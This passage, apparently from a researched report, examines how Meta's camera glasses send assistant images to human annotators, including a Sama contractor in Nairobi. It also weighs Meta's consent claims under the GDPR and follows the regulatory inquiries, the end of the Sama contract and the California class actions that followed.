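Surprisingly, the Icelandic version's section on improving products covers the optional extra data, location data from navigation and bug reports about Meta's wristbands, but not the pictures people send to the assistant. Read on its own, it suggests that Meta doesn't use these pictures for training in Sweden, and perhaps that annotators don't see them.

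But an omission isn't enough for me to conclude that. Meta's general privacy policy also applies, and it may permit more. "Providing the service" includes making sure that it works properly, and Meta could argue that a person who checks the assistant's answers is doing that. This version also took effect a week after the Swedish article came out, so the wording may have been different when the reporters tested their pair.

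Sunglass Hut's date for the start of AI training on EU interactions, 27 May 2026, may be correct. According to Reuters' *Meta to use public posts, AI interactions to train models in EU* (2025), Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' interactions with its AI. Meta may have started with chats on Facebook and Instagram that year and added the glasses in 2026. That would fit the glasses policy, which still didn't mention training on pictures in March 2026. If so, the pictures the reporters took in autumn 2025 probably weren't used for training.

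Meta has also split its AI terms by region. *The Rest*, a Somantix Ledger newsletter item about changes to terms of service, lists separate versions for the United Kingdom, Brazil, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the rest of the world. An American article about the glasses may therefore describe terms that don't apply to an owner in Sweden.

### The dispute over consent

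Meta said after publication that it gets clear consent from users for human review. The newspapers and UploadVR found no way to use the assistant without allowing that review. Gioino referred to users who opted into data sharing, but this doesn't establish that users consented to the review, because the optional setting, Additional Data, doesn't include pictures.

A woman in Gothenburg might decline Additional Data when she sets up her glasses, then turn on Meta AI to translate menus. When she asked about a menu, the glasses would send Meta a picture of it, perhaps with her friend's face at the edge. Declining Additional Data wouldn't prevent this, because that choice covers only statistics about how she uses the glasses.

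Meta could justify using the picture to improve its AI by pointing out that she chose to turn on the assistant under terms that allow human review. She could answer that she agreed to have a menu translated, and that nobody offered her a translation without human review.

The claim of consent is harder to accept because Meta states in its UK policy that it uses pictures from the assistant to improve its AI on the basis of its "legitimate interests". In European and British law, this is an alternative to consent that companies use when they don't ask people for permission. A Meta spokesperson may have meant "consent" in the everyday sense that nobody is forced to turn on the assistant, but in the UK, at least, Meta doesn't rely on legal consent for these pictures.

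Tom's Guide's *Meta sued over smart glasses privacy claims* says that users cannot fully opt out because voice recordings are stored. It also says the footage people share with Meta AI includes anything they send "by using voice commands". That is too broad, because it would include private photos taken by voice command.

The critics sometimes exaggerate too. An owner who never turns on the assistant can still take photos and videos with the button, but the American complaint, according to MediaLaws, alleges that anyone who refuses the data processing is left with frames that have "no AI or smart functionality whatsoever". Losing the assistant matters much more to a blind owner who bought the glasses to have letters read aloud.

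In September 2026, Meta introduced a setting that lets wearers stop the company from storing their pictures, so UploadVR's finding is now out of date. The setting also weakens any argument that the assistant can't work without human review, because the assistant still answers questions when storage is off. But wearers have to find the setting and change it, and those who have never heard of the annotators have little reason to look for it.

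### What European law requires

The GDPR generally doesn't apply to people who film at home for purely private purposes, so the man who left his glasses on the bedside table might not have broken it. But it does cover a company that collects the recording. According to Sunglass Hut's sheet, Meta is the "data controller" for the glasses, which means it decides why and how the data is used and is legally responsible for it.

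A controller has to tell people in plain language what data it collects, why, and who receives it. Petter Flink, a security specialist at the Swedish privacy authority IMY, told the newspapers that users have little idea what happens behind the scenes. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, thought that many don't even realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant. The Decoder reports that she saw the nature of the videos as a strong sign of this. Noyb has brought several cases against Meta, so Sardeli is hardly neutral, but even a wearer who knew the camera was recording would have been poorly informed if they didn't know about the reviewers.

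Meta also needs a legal basis for each purpose. Translating the menu is easy to justify, because the woman in Gothenburg asked for it and Meta can't do it without the picture. Using the same picture to improve the assistant is a separate purpose, for which Meta would most likely rely on consent or legitimate interests.

Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given. It may not count as freely given if a company makes a service depend on permission for something the service doesn't need, which is what the newspapers and UploadVR described. If Meta relies on legitimate interests instead, it doesn't need permission, but it has to show that it has a proper purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people recorded don't outweigh its own.

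Meta could make a good argument for letting annotators see a picture of two onions. It wants the assistant to recognise vegetables, pictures of ordinary kitchens help with that, and the owner loses little. The same argument would almost certainly fail for a picture of someone on the toilet. But Meta collects both pictures in the same way, without knowing in advance what they show. Its argument therefore depends on how well it can remove intimate pictures before a person sees them.

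People can also object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data, and the company then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Meta's European policy mentions this right. This right is less useful than a switch in the app, because wearers have to know about the processing before they can object to it.

The GDPR has stricter rules for information about someone's sex life. Meta would need explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions, and could not rely on legitimate interests alone. For a clip of a couple having sex, the wearer's consent would not cover the partner. These rules would apply even if Meta didn't want such clips and kept them out of training, because the GDPR also covers collecting a recording and showing it to a contractor.

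Sardeli told the newspapers that Meta should need explicit consent for AI training in general, because in practice users lose control of material once it has gone into a model. Training on a picture slightly changes a very large number of values inside the model, and deleting the picture afterwards doesn't change them back. A company could retrain the model without the picture, but that is far too expensive to do whenever a customer asks.

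Sardeli said that transparency and a legal basis would be lacking "if this happens in Europe", but neither the test nor the annotators' accounts establish that European pictures reached Nairobi.

### From Luleå to Nairobi

If they did, Meta also had to follow the GDPR's rules on sending personal data out of Europe. Whether Meta copies the picture to a server in Kenya or lets an annotator open it from there makes little difference, because European regulators treat access from another country by a separate company, such as Sama, as a transfer.

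A transfer is easiest to make lawful when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that the receiving country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without special arrangements. Kenya had no such decision when the Swedish article came out, although The Decoder reported that the EU and Kenya had begun talks about one in May 2024.

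Sama's work may still have been legal. Companies send data to many countries without an adequacy decision by signing standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. The recipient promises to protect the data, and the people concerned can enforce some of these promises. But the sender also has to check whether local law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If local authorities could demand the data without proper court oversight, for example, the sender might need to encrypt it or keep it in Europe. Encrypting the footage on its way to Nairobi would offer only limited protection, since annotators have to see it to label it.

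Petra Wierup, a lawyer at IMY, told the newspapers that if Meta is the controller, the protection must extend to its subcontractors outside Europe and be no weaker there. A Meta executive whom the newspapers did not name made a similar point in Meta's defence, saying that where the data goes matters less than whether equivalent rules apply. This is largely right as a statement of the law. Sama's ban on phones might even protect a picture better than a Dublin office where everyone keeps a phone on their desk.

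Wierup and the executive agree on the principle, but their agreement doesn't show whether the protection in Nairobi was equivalent. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the contract between Meta and Sama and Meta's assessment of Kenyan law. After publication, the British privacy regulator opened an inquiry, and a parliamentary question brought the matter to the European Commission.

An adequacy decision for Kenya would simplify these transfers, but the woman filmed in the shower would presumably object just as much to an annotator in Stockholm seeing the footage.

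### Meta's answer before publication

Meta took two months to reply to the newspapers' questions, and then mainly referred them to its terms and privacy policy.

A reader who follows that reference can work out roughly where the reviewed images came from. The documents are much vaguer about whether Swedish recordings could reach workers abroad. Meta writes that it shares data with vendors and service providers, and The Decoder quotes Meta's explanation that data moves around the world because "Meta is a company that operates globally." A Swedish owner can't tell from either statement whether a picture could reach Kenya.

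Meta disguises voices, according to its voice notice, but its policy for the glasses doesn't describe any filter for faces or naked bodies, so it leaves unanswered the question of what keeps sensitive pictures away from annotators. The former employees had told the newspapers about automatic blurring, but Meta described it publicly only after the article came out. Meta may have good reasons not to reveal exactly how its filter works, but it could have told the reporters that it had one and whether pictures from Sweden ever went to Nairobi.

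## What Meta, Sama, regulators and courts did next

After publication, Meta confirmed that contractors sometimes look at what people share with Meta AI, and said other companies do the same. In statements to the BBC and Fortune, it neither confirmed nor denied that annotators had seen couples having sex or a woman changing her clothes in front of a forgotten pair of glasses. Meta could check this better than anyone else, because the annotators worked in its software and it may still have some of the clips.

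### The end of the contract

In March 2026 Meta paused its work with Sama "while we looked into these claims", it told the BBC the following month. By then it had ended the contract. Meta said this was because "they don't meet our standards", according to the BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

Meta didn't say which standards it meant or what it had learned about the workers' claims. Regulators were asking questions and customers were suing, so Meta had good reason to say so if it had found the claims were false. Its silence is only weak evidence that it couldn't refute them, because companies facing lawsuits often say as little as possible whatever the facts are.

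Sama rejected the criticism. It told the BBC that it had always met its clients' standards for operations, security and quality, and that "at no point were we notified of any failure". Both companies could be telling the truth, since a client can lose confidence in a supplier without warning it first. Sama also had other clients to reassure, so it was unlikely to admit to poor work.

Poor work at Sama wouldn't explain the intimate footage, because the annotators labelled what Meta sent them. If a bathroom scene got past Meta's filter, Sama could discover it only when somebody in Nairobi opened the clip.

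Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had spoken with workers on the glasses contract, thinks Meta wanted to stop them talking about human review. He told the BBC that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". The timing is consistent with his view. The employees who met the reporters had signed confidentiality agreements, and a client could easily regard the interviews as a breach of security. But Wambalo presented this as his own opinion, and he is a petitioner in the Facebook moderators' case against Meta and Sama. Meta has not addressed his point, although the BBC asked it to respond.

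Even if Wambalo is right, that doesn't make the scenes the annotators described more likely to be true, because a company that wants secrecy might drop a supplier over either an accurate leak or an exaggerated one. Meta may also just have wanted a supplier that wasn't in the news, since its Facebook moderation contract with Sama had already brought years of bad publicity.

### The redundancies

Caleb Sama (2026), in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends*, reports that the company gave notice to 1,108 employees on 16 April, with the cuts to take effect before the end of the month. (Caleb Sama is the editor of the Kenyan site Techweez, not the company.) Sama had tried to negotiate with Meta, without success. It promised the laid-off workers counselling and help with the transition.

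Workers reportedly had six days' notice. Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to announce redundancies at least a month ahead and to give each worker a month's notice or a month's pay. Six days would be too short unless Sama had announced its plans earlier and paid each worker the month's pay.

The Act also sets minimum severance of 15 days' pay for each completed year. Grace, the night-shift worker who lost her job in these cuts, had been at Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings a month. If a day's pay is a thirtieth of that, Sama owed her at least 150,000 shillings, or about $1,150.

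The 1,108 job losses indicate how large Meta's contract was, but not how many people saw footage from the glasses. Caleb Sama writes that most of the workers were on Meta projects and that this work included the glasses. The newspapers had interviewed just over thirty Sama employees, and not all of them worked for Meta. So at least 97 per cent of the people who lost their jobs had probably never spoken to the reporters.

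Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the moderators, had warned Meta and Sama in early March that she would take legal action over any retaliation against the workers. It would be hard to prove that Meta ended the contract in retaliation, because Meta can say it was dissatisfied with Sama. But annotators elsewhere in Nairobi could reasonably conclude that if they talk to a journalist, their colleagues might lose their jobs too. After the redundancies, Mutemi told the BBC that Kenyans had heard this work described as their way into the AI industry, and called it "a very flimsy foundation".

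Human review continued without Sama. In September a Meta spokesperson told Fortune that "if you use Meta AI, we may review that data" to improve the company's products. Other contractors have presumably taken over the work Sama did in Nairobi. The change does little for wearers who objected to strangers seeing inside their bathrooms if reviewers in another country can still do so, although wearers can now turn off the storage of pictures.

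### Letters from London and Dublin

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, wrote to Meta soon after the article came out and called it "concerning". By 5 March the Irish Data Protection Commission had written too, as Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*. Both wanted to know how Meta protected people's privacy. Such a letter is a much smaller step than a formal investigation, and the public usually doesn't see the reply.

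The Irish regulator matters most for Swedish owners because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads cases that affect several member states. The Swedish authority, IMY, can pass on complaints and object to a draft decision, but it can't usually fine Meta on its own. Two IMY staff members commented in the original article, but there is no sign that IMY has since opened a case. The Irish regulator could fine Meta up to four per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be several billion dollars.

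On 4 March, 35 members of the European Parliament, led by the Swedish Social Democrats Adnan Dibrani and Heléne Fritzon, asked the European Commission how it would make Meta follow the rules on consent and on data transfers outside the EU. Their question, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026), also asked for an assessment of the privacy risks of changing the GDPR. The Commission was proposing changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and critics thought these might make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*.

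The politicians took all their facts from the newspapers. The Commission has to answer such a question, but the power to inspect Meta's review system or fine the company under the GDPR belongs to the national regulators. By early December 2026, neither the British nor the Irish regulator appeared to have published any findings.

### The Hamburg test

Hamburg's data protection commissioner tested the glasses. Staff took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta, monitored the phone app's traffic, examined data stored on the phone and asked Meta for the data it held. Rijo (2026) describes the 53-page report in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*.

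Accidental activations were rare in the tests. The glasses responded almost only to the wearer, probably because of how the five microphones are arranged. Words that resemble the wake phrase, such as "metamorphosis", sometimes started a recording, but the software generally detected the mistake and stopped.

This makes accidental activation a less likely source for much of what the annotators saw, but doesn't rule it out, because something that rarely happens in a laboratory can still happen every day across millions of pairs of glasses. Dialogue in a pornographic film is also less likely to have started the assistant, because the voice would have come from a loudspeaker and not from the wearer.

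The best explanation for the bedside-table footage is that the wearer forgot to end a Live AI session. That doesn't require a misheard phrase, so the test provides little evidence for or against it. The investigators probably couldn't have tested Live AI with an ordinary German account, since Meta offered it only in the United States and Canada.

They did confirm that the capture light is unreliable. People could easily miss it, depending on the distance, angle and surrounding light. On second-generation glasses, it stayed off when the wearer asked the assistant about the surroundings, as Meta had described in its paper on bystanders, so a partner watching for the light could miss the query.

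Like the Swedish reporters, the investigators found that most of the app's traffic was encrypted. They could read only a diagnostic log that sent Meta the phone's model, its software version and a permanent identifier each time the app synchronised. They also found database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group" in the app's storage, but the tables were empty, and the investigators concluded that no facial recognition was running.

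The Hamburg regulator agreed with much of the newspapers' criticism on legal grounds. It held that Meta usually has no legal basis for training its AI on recordings of other people, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). It also held that wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends, because the glasses don't give those people enough warning to consent. The woman in the bedroom was probably the wearer's wife, so the rule for wearers might not have protected her. But the objection to training would still apply, because the exception for family and friends doesn't cover Meta.

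The report from Hamburg isn't an order, and Meta can disagree with it. Examining the glasses in a German laboratory also can't show what appeared on annotators' screens in Nairobi.

### Attention shifts to covert filming

Other authorities and campaigners focused on wearers who secretly film strangers. In August the German organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint in Frankfurt against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. HateAid argued in its press release *Big Brother is watching* (2026) that selling a working camera that looks like ordinary glasses is a crime in Germany, and asked for a ban on the second-generation Wayfarer. In October an EU watchdog demanded that such glasses give clear warnings when they record, according to The Standard's *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording*.

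South Africa's Information Regulator met Meta in September and said that no single law in the country covers smart glasses (van Rooyen, 2026, *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses*). By late November, smart glasses faced bans, court cases and criminal investigations around the world, just as Meta's went on sale in South Africa (TechCentral, 2026, *The world is getting nervous about smart glasses*).

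A ban on sales would prevent both problems, but a brighter light or a louder warning would do little about human review.

### The Kenyan investigation

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner is in the best position to find out what happened at Sama. On 6 March the Oversight Lab, a campaign group that Mutemi heads, petitioned it to investigate. The group complained that Meta uses personal data to train AI and that annotators who have to watch disturbing footage lack protection, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC Investigate Ray-Ban*. The group also raised the case of a man who had secretly filmed Kenyan women, which had caused outrage shortly before the Swedish article appeared.

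On 31 March the office replied that it had already begun an investigation, which included the use of personal data to train Meta's AI. It promised to publish its findings, as Tongola (2026) reported in *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*. By then, more than 150 organisations and individuals had backed the request.

Kenya's Data Protection Act applies to companies established in the country even if the people in the recordings live elsewhere, so the commissioner could examine how Sama handled a picture taken in a bathroom in Ohio, for example. The Act also lets the commissioner summon witnesses and demand information. Investigators could question several annotators separately about the bedside table clip and compare their answers with the written instructions for sensitive footage. Answering a summons would also be much safer for an annotator than breaking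 a confidentiality agreement to talk to a reporter.

The end of the contract probably made the investigation harder. Sama announced the redundancies two weeks after the office confirmed it was investigating, so many of the likely witnesses have since left. The clips would be in Meta's systems, probably outside Kenya, and Meta may have deleted some of them under its normal rules.

The Act caps any fine at five million shillings (about $38,000) or one per cent of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. A public finding that the annotators' accounts were accurate would do Meta far more harm than the fine, because lawyers in other countries could use it.

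The office had apparently published no findings by early December. Lydia Chelagat, the nominee to succeed Immaculate Kassait as commissioner, still had to be vetted by the National Assembly, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya's Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*.

Former annotators might also bring their own cases. Kenya's Court of Appeal has confirmed in the moderators' litigation that people can sue Meta in Kenya, according to BAKE. The Oversight Lab and the Africa Tech Workers Movement have challenged in court proposed changes to employment law that they argue would give companies like Meta immunity for violations of workers' rights. If those changes took effect, an annotator harmed by the footage might be able to sue only Sama, even though Meta chose what footage to send.

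### The lawsuits in California

Five days after the article appeared, owners of the glasses sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco. The case, *Bartone v. Meta*, is named after Gina Bartone, a buyer from New Jersey, and Judge Edward Chen is hearing it. The other defendant is Luxottica of America, part of the group that makes and sells the glasses with Meta. Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, lists 19 plaintiffs, who want to represent everyone in the same position through a class action.

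Two more groups of owners sued in the same court that month and named Sama as a defendant too. Aimee Stearns and Eric Yepez, of Fresno, California, filed on 13 March, and Steven Beltran and two others filed on 16 March. The court has since combined suits over the glasses, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

The first of the plaintiffs' two main arguments is that Meta deceived buyers by advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Bartone says she wouldn't have bought them, or would have paid less, if she had known strangers might see her recordings. To win on this point, the buyers need to show that the advertising was misleading and cost them money, but not that anybody in Nairobi watched their recordings.

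The plaintiffs also argue that Meta unlawfully intercepted what wearers said and did. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Beltran's lawyers at Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy rely on the federal Wiretap Act and similar eavesdropping laws in California and Illinois. Federal law usually allows a recording if one participant in the conversation consents, so Meta can argue that it was a participant because the wearer was talking to Meta AI.

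That defence is strong when someone says "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" but much weaker when the glasses activate by mistake while the wearer is talking to a partner, because neither of them is addressing Meta. But the Wiretap Act covers only intentional interception, and Meta would argue that a misheard phrase is an accident. The plaintiffs could reply that Meta knew about these accidents and chose to keep the recordings for up to 90 days after detecting them.

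Suing Sama may help the plaintiffs show that an outsider saw their recordings. Meta would probably answer that Sama was working on its behalf, much like Meta's own employees. California courts have disagreed about when a contractor counts as an outsider. Some ask whether the contractor could use the recordings for its own purposes, and it isn't clear that Sama could.

Interception claims are also worth far more money than overpayment claims. If a million buyers had each overpaid by $30, Meta would owe them $30 million. But California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation per buyer would come to $5 billion. The numbers of buyers and violations are hypothetical, but the difference helps explain why lawyers put both kinds of claim in the same lawsuit.

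The plaintiffs also claim invasion of privacy and negligence, among other things. Bartone's lawyers call the glasses "an unreasonably dangerous product" because badly paid contractors could misuse intimate recordings. Their example comes from a different company, where an outside vendor's employees sold customer records. Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, described a 230-page complaint in September that likewise combines wiretapping and product defect claims.

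### What the plaintiffs know at first hand

The plaintiffs can testify about the advertisements they saw and the prices they paid. Stearns bought three models over five years, and one of Beltran's fellow plaintiffs paid about $299 on Amazon. But the three complaints from March add no first-hand evidence about what the annotators saw, and the lawyers rely on the newspapers' interviews for that.

Bartone's lawyers claim that Meta sent Sama recordings from her own glasses, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but don't know directly. They could hardly have direct knowledge at this stage, since the app doesn't show owners whether anybody has looked at a picture. In Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the lawyers for Stearns and Yepez say they expect to find more evidence during the case.

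The court filings made some details from the newspaper reports more dramatic. The worker who described the bedside table said that the woman "changes her clothes", but in Stearns's complaint the recording shows her naked. A worker said that people who ask questions are "gone", but Bartone's lawyers write that those who raise concerns "are fired". They also write that workers say the blurring of faces "does not work", though the former Meta employee had said only that it sometimes fails.

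Beltran's lawyers go furthest, claiming that the glasses send recordings to Meta and Sama even when the owner simply presses the button. This contradicts Meta's description of the private gallery, and the Swedish investigation didn't establish it. Stearns's lawyers allege that Meta trained its AI on recordings that began without the wake phrase, but one worker had only guessed that the people in the clips didn't know about the camera. The newspaper article is therefore a better source than the complaints for what the annotators said.

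### Bystanders join the case

On 31 August the lawyers in the Bartone case expanded the suit to include people who appeared in recordings but had never bought or worn the glasses. Dozens of consumers had joined the suit by then, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. The lawyers argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to let people overseas view the recording, Hong (2026) reports in *'Feeding the beast'*.

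Unlike owners, bystanders never accepted Meta's terms, so Meta can't answer them by pointing to a sentence about human review. But they have more trouble proving that they belong in the case. Bartone at least knows that she used the glasses. Someone who walked past a wearer in a shopping street may not know that the camera was on, or that the picture went to a reviewer.

The bystanders with the strongest claims may be the least likely to come forward. In California, a person can sue for invasion of privacy if someone intrudes on a private place or conversation in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A woman filmed undressing in her bedroom would have a far stronger claim than a pedestrian filmed in a crowd. But she would first have to learn that the clip exists, and then might have to sue over a recording her husband made.

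Ryan Clarkson, one of the lead lawyers, told Fortune that his side had heard from many people who had encountered wearers in everyday life. These witnesses could give new first-hand evidence of how wearers use the glasses in public, but not of what happened to the pictures afterwards.

A Meta spokesperson told Fortune, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," and repeated that the company may review what people send to Meta AI and takes steps to remove identifying information. As Harrison Dupré explains, the plaintiffs accuse Meta of false advertising over the same human review that the spokesperson described as normal. Both sides agree that people look at some of the pictures, but they disagree about whether Meta told its customers and whether the law allows the review.

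### The October suit and the state of the litigation

In a suit from October 2026, a user says his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he hadn't said the words that start the assistant, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Unlike the plaintiffs in March, he is describing what his own glasses did.

His claim fits what Meta calls false wakes, which Meta admits happen. It would also fit the Hamburg tests if he had said something that resembled the wake phrase. The phone app could help settle this, because the Hamburg investigators found that it logs when the assistant listened and what it answered, with the time of each step. If the log showed ten recordings in a week and the audio contained no "Hey Meta", that would be much stronger evidence than one recording triggered by a similar-sounding word such as "metamorphosis".

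But this would be evidence about recordings of speech, and wouldn't show that the glasses had also taken a picture or that an annotator had listened to the recordings. So Meta could lose this suit without anyone testing the annotators' accounts of footage showing toilet visits and sex.

Hong wrote on 4 September that nobody had yet proved the allegations in the main case, and there is no sign of a ruling on them by early December. Meta can ask Judge Chen to dismiss the claims before the two sides exchange evidence. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that what the plaintiffs say is true and decides whether it would break the law. A ruling against Meta would therefore let the case continue without confirming anything the annotators said.

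In the next stage of the case, the plaintiffs could demand Meta's instructions to reviewers, its records of how often the filter failed and its contract with Sama. They could also seek testimony from former annotators. If annotators had a way to mark clips as sensitive, Meta's records might show how many they marked. The public might still not see this evidence. Meta would probably ask the court to keep much of it confidential, and many class actions settle before trial.
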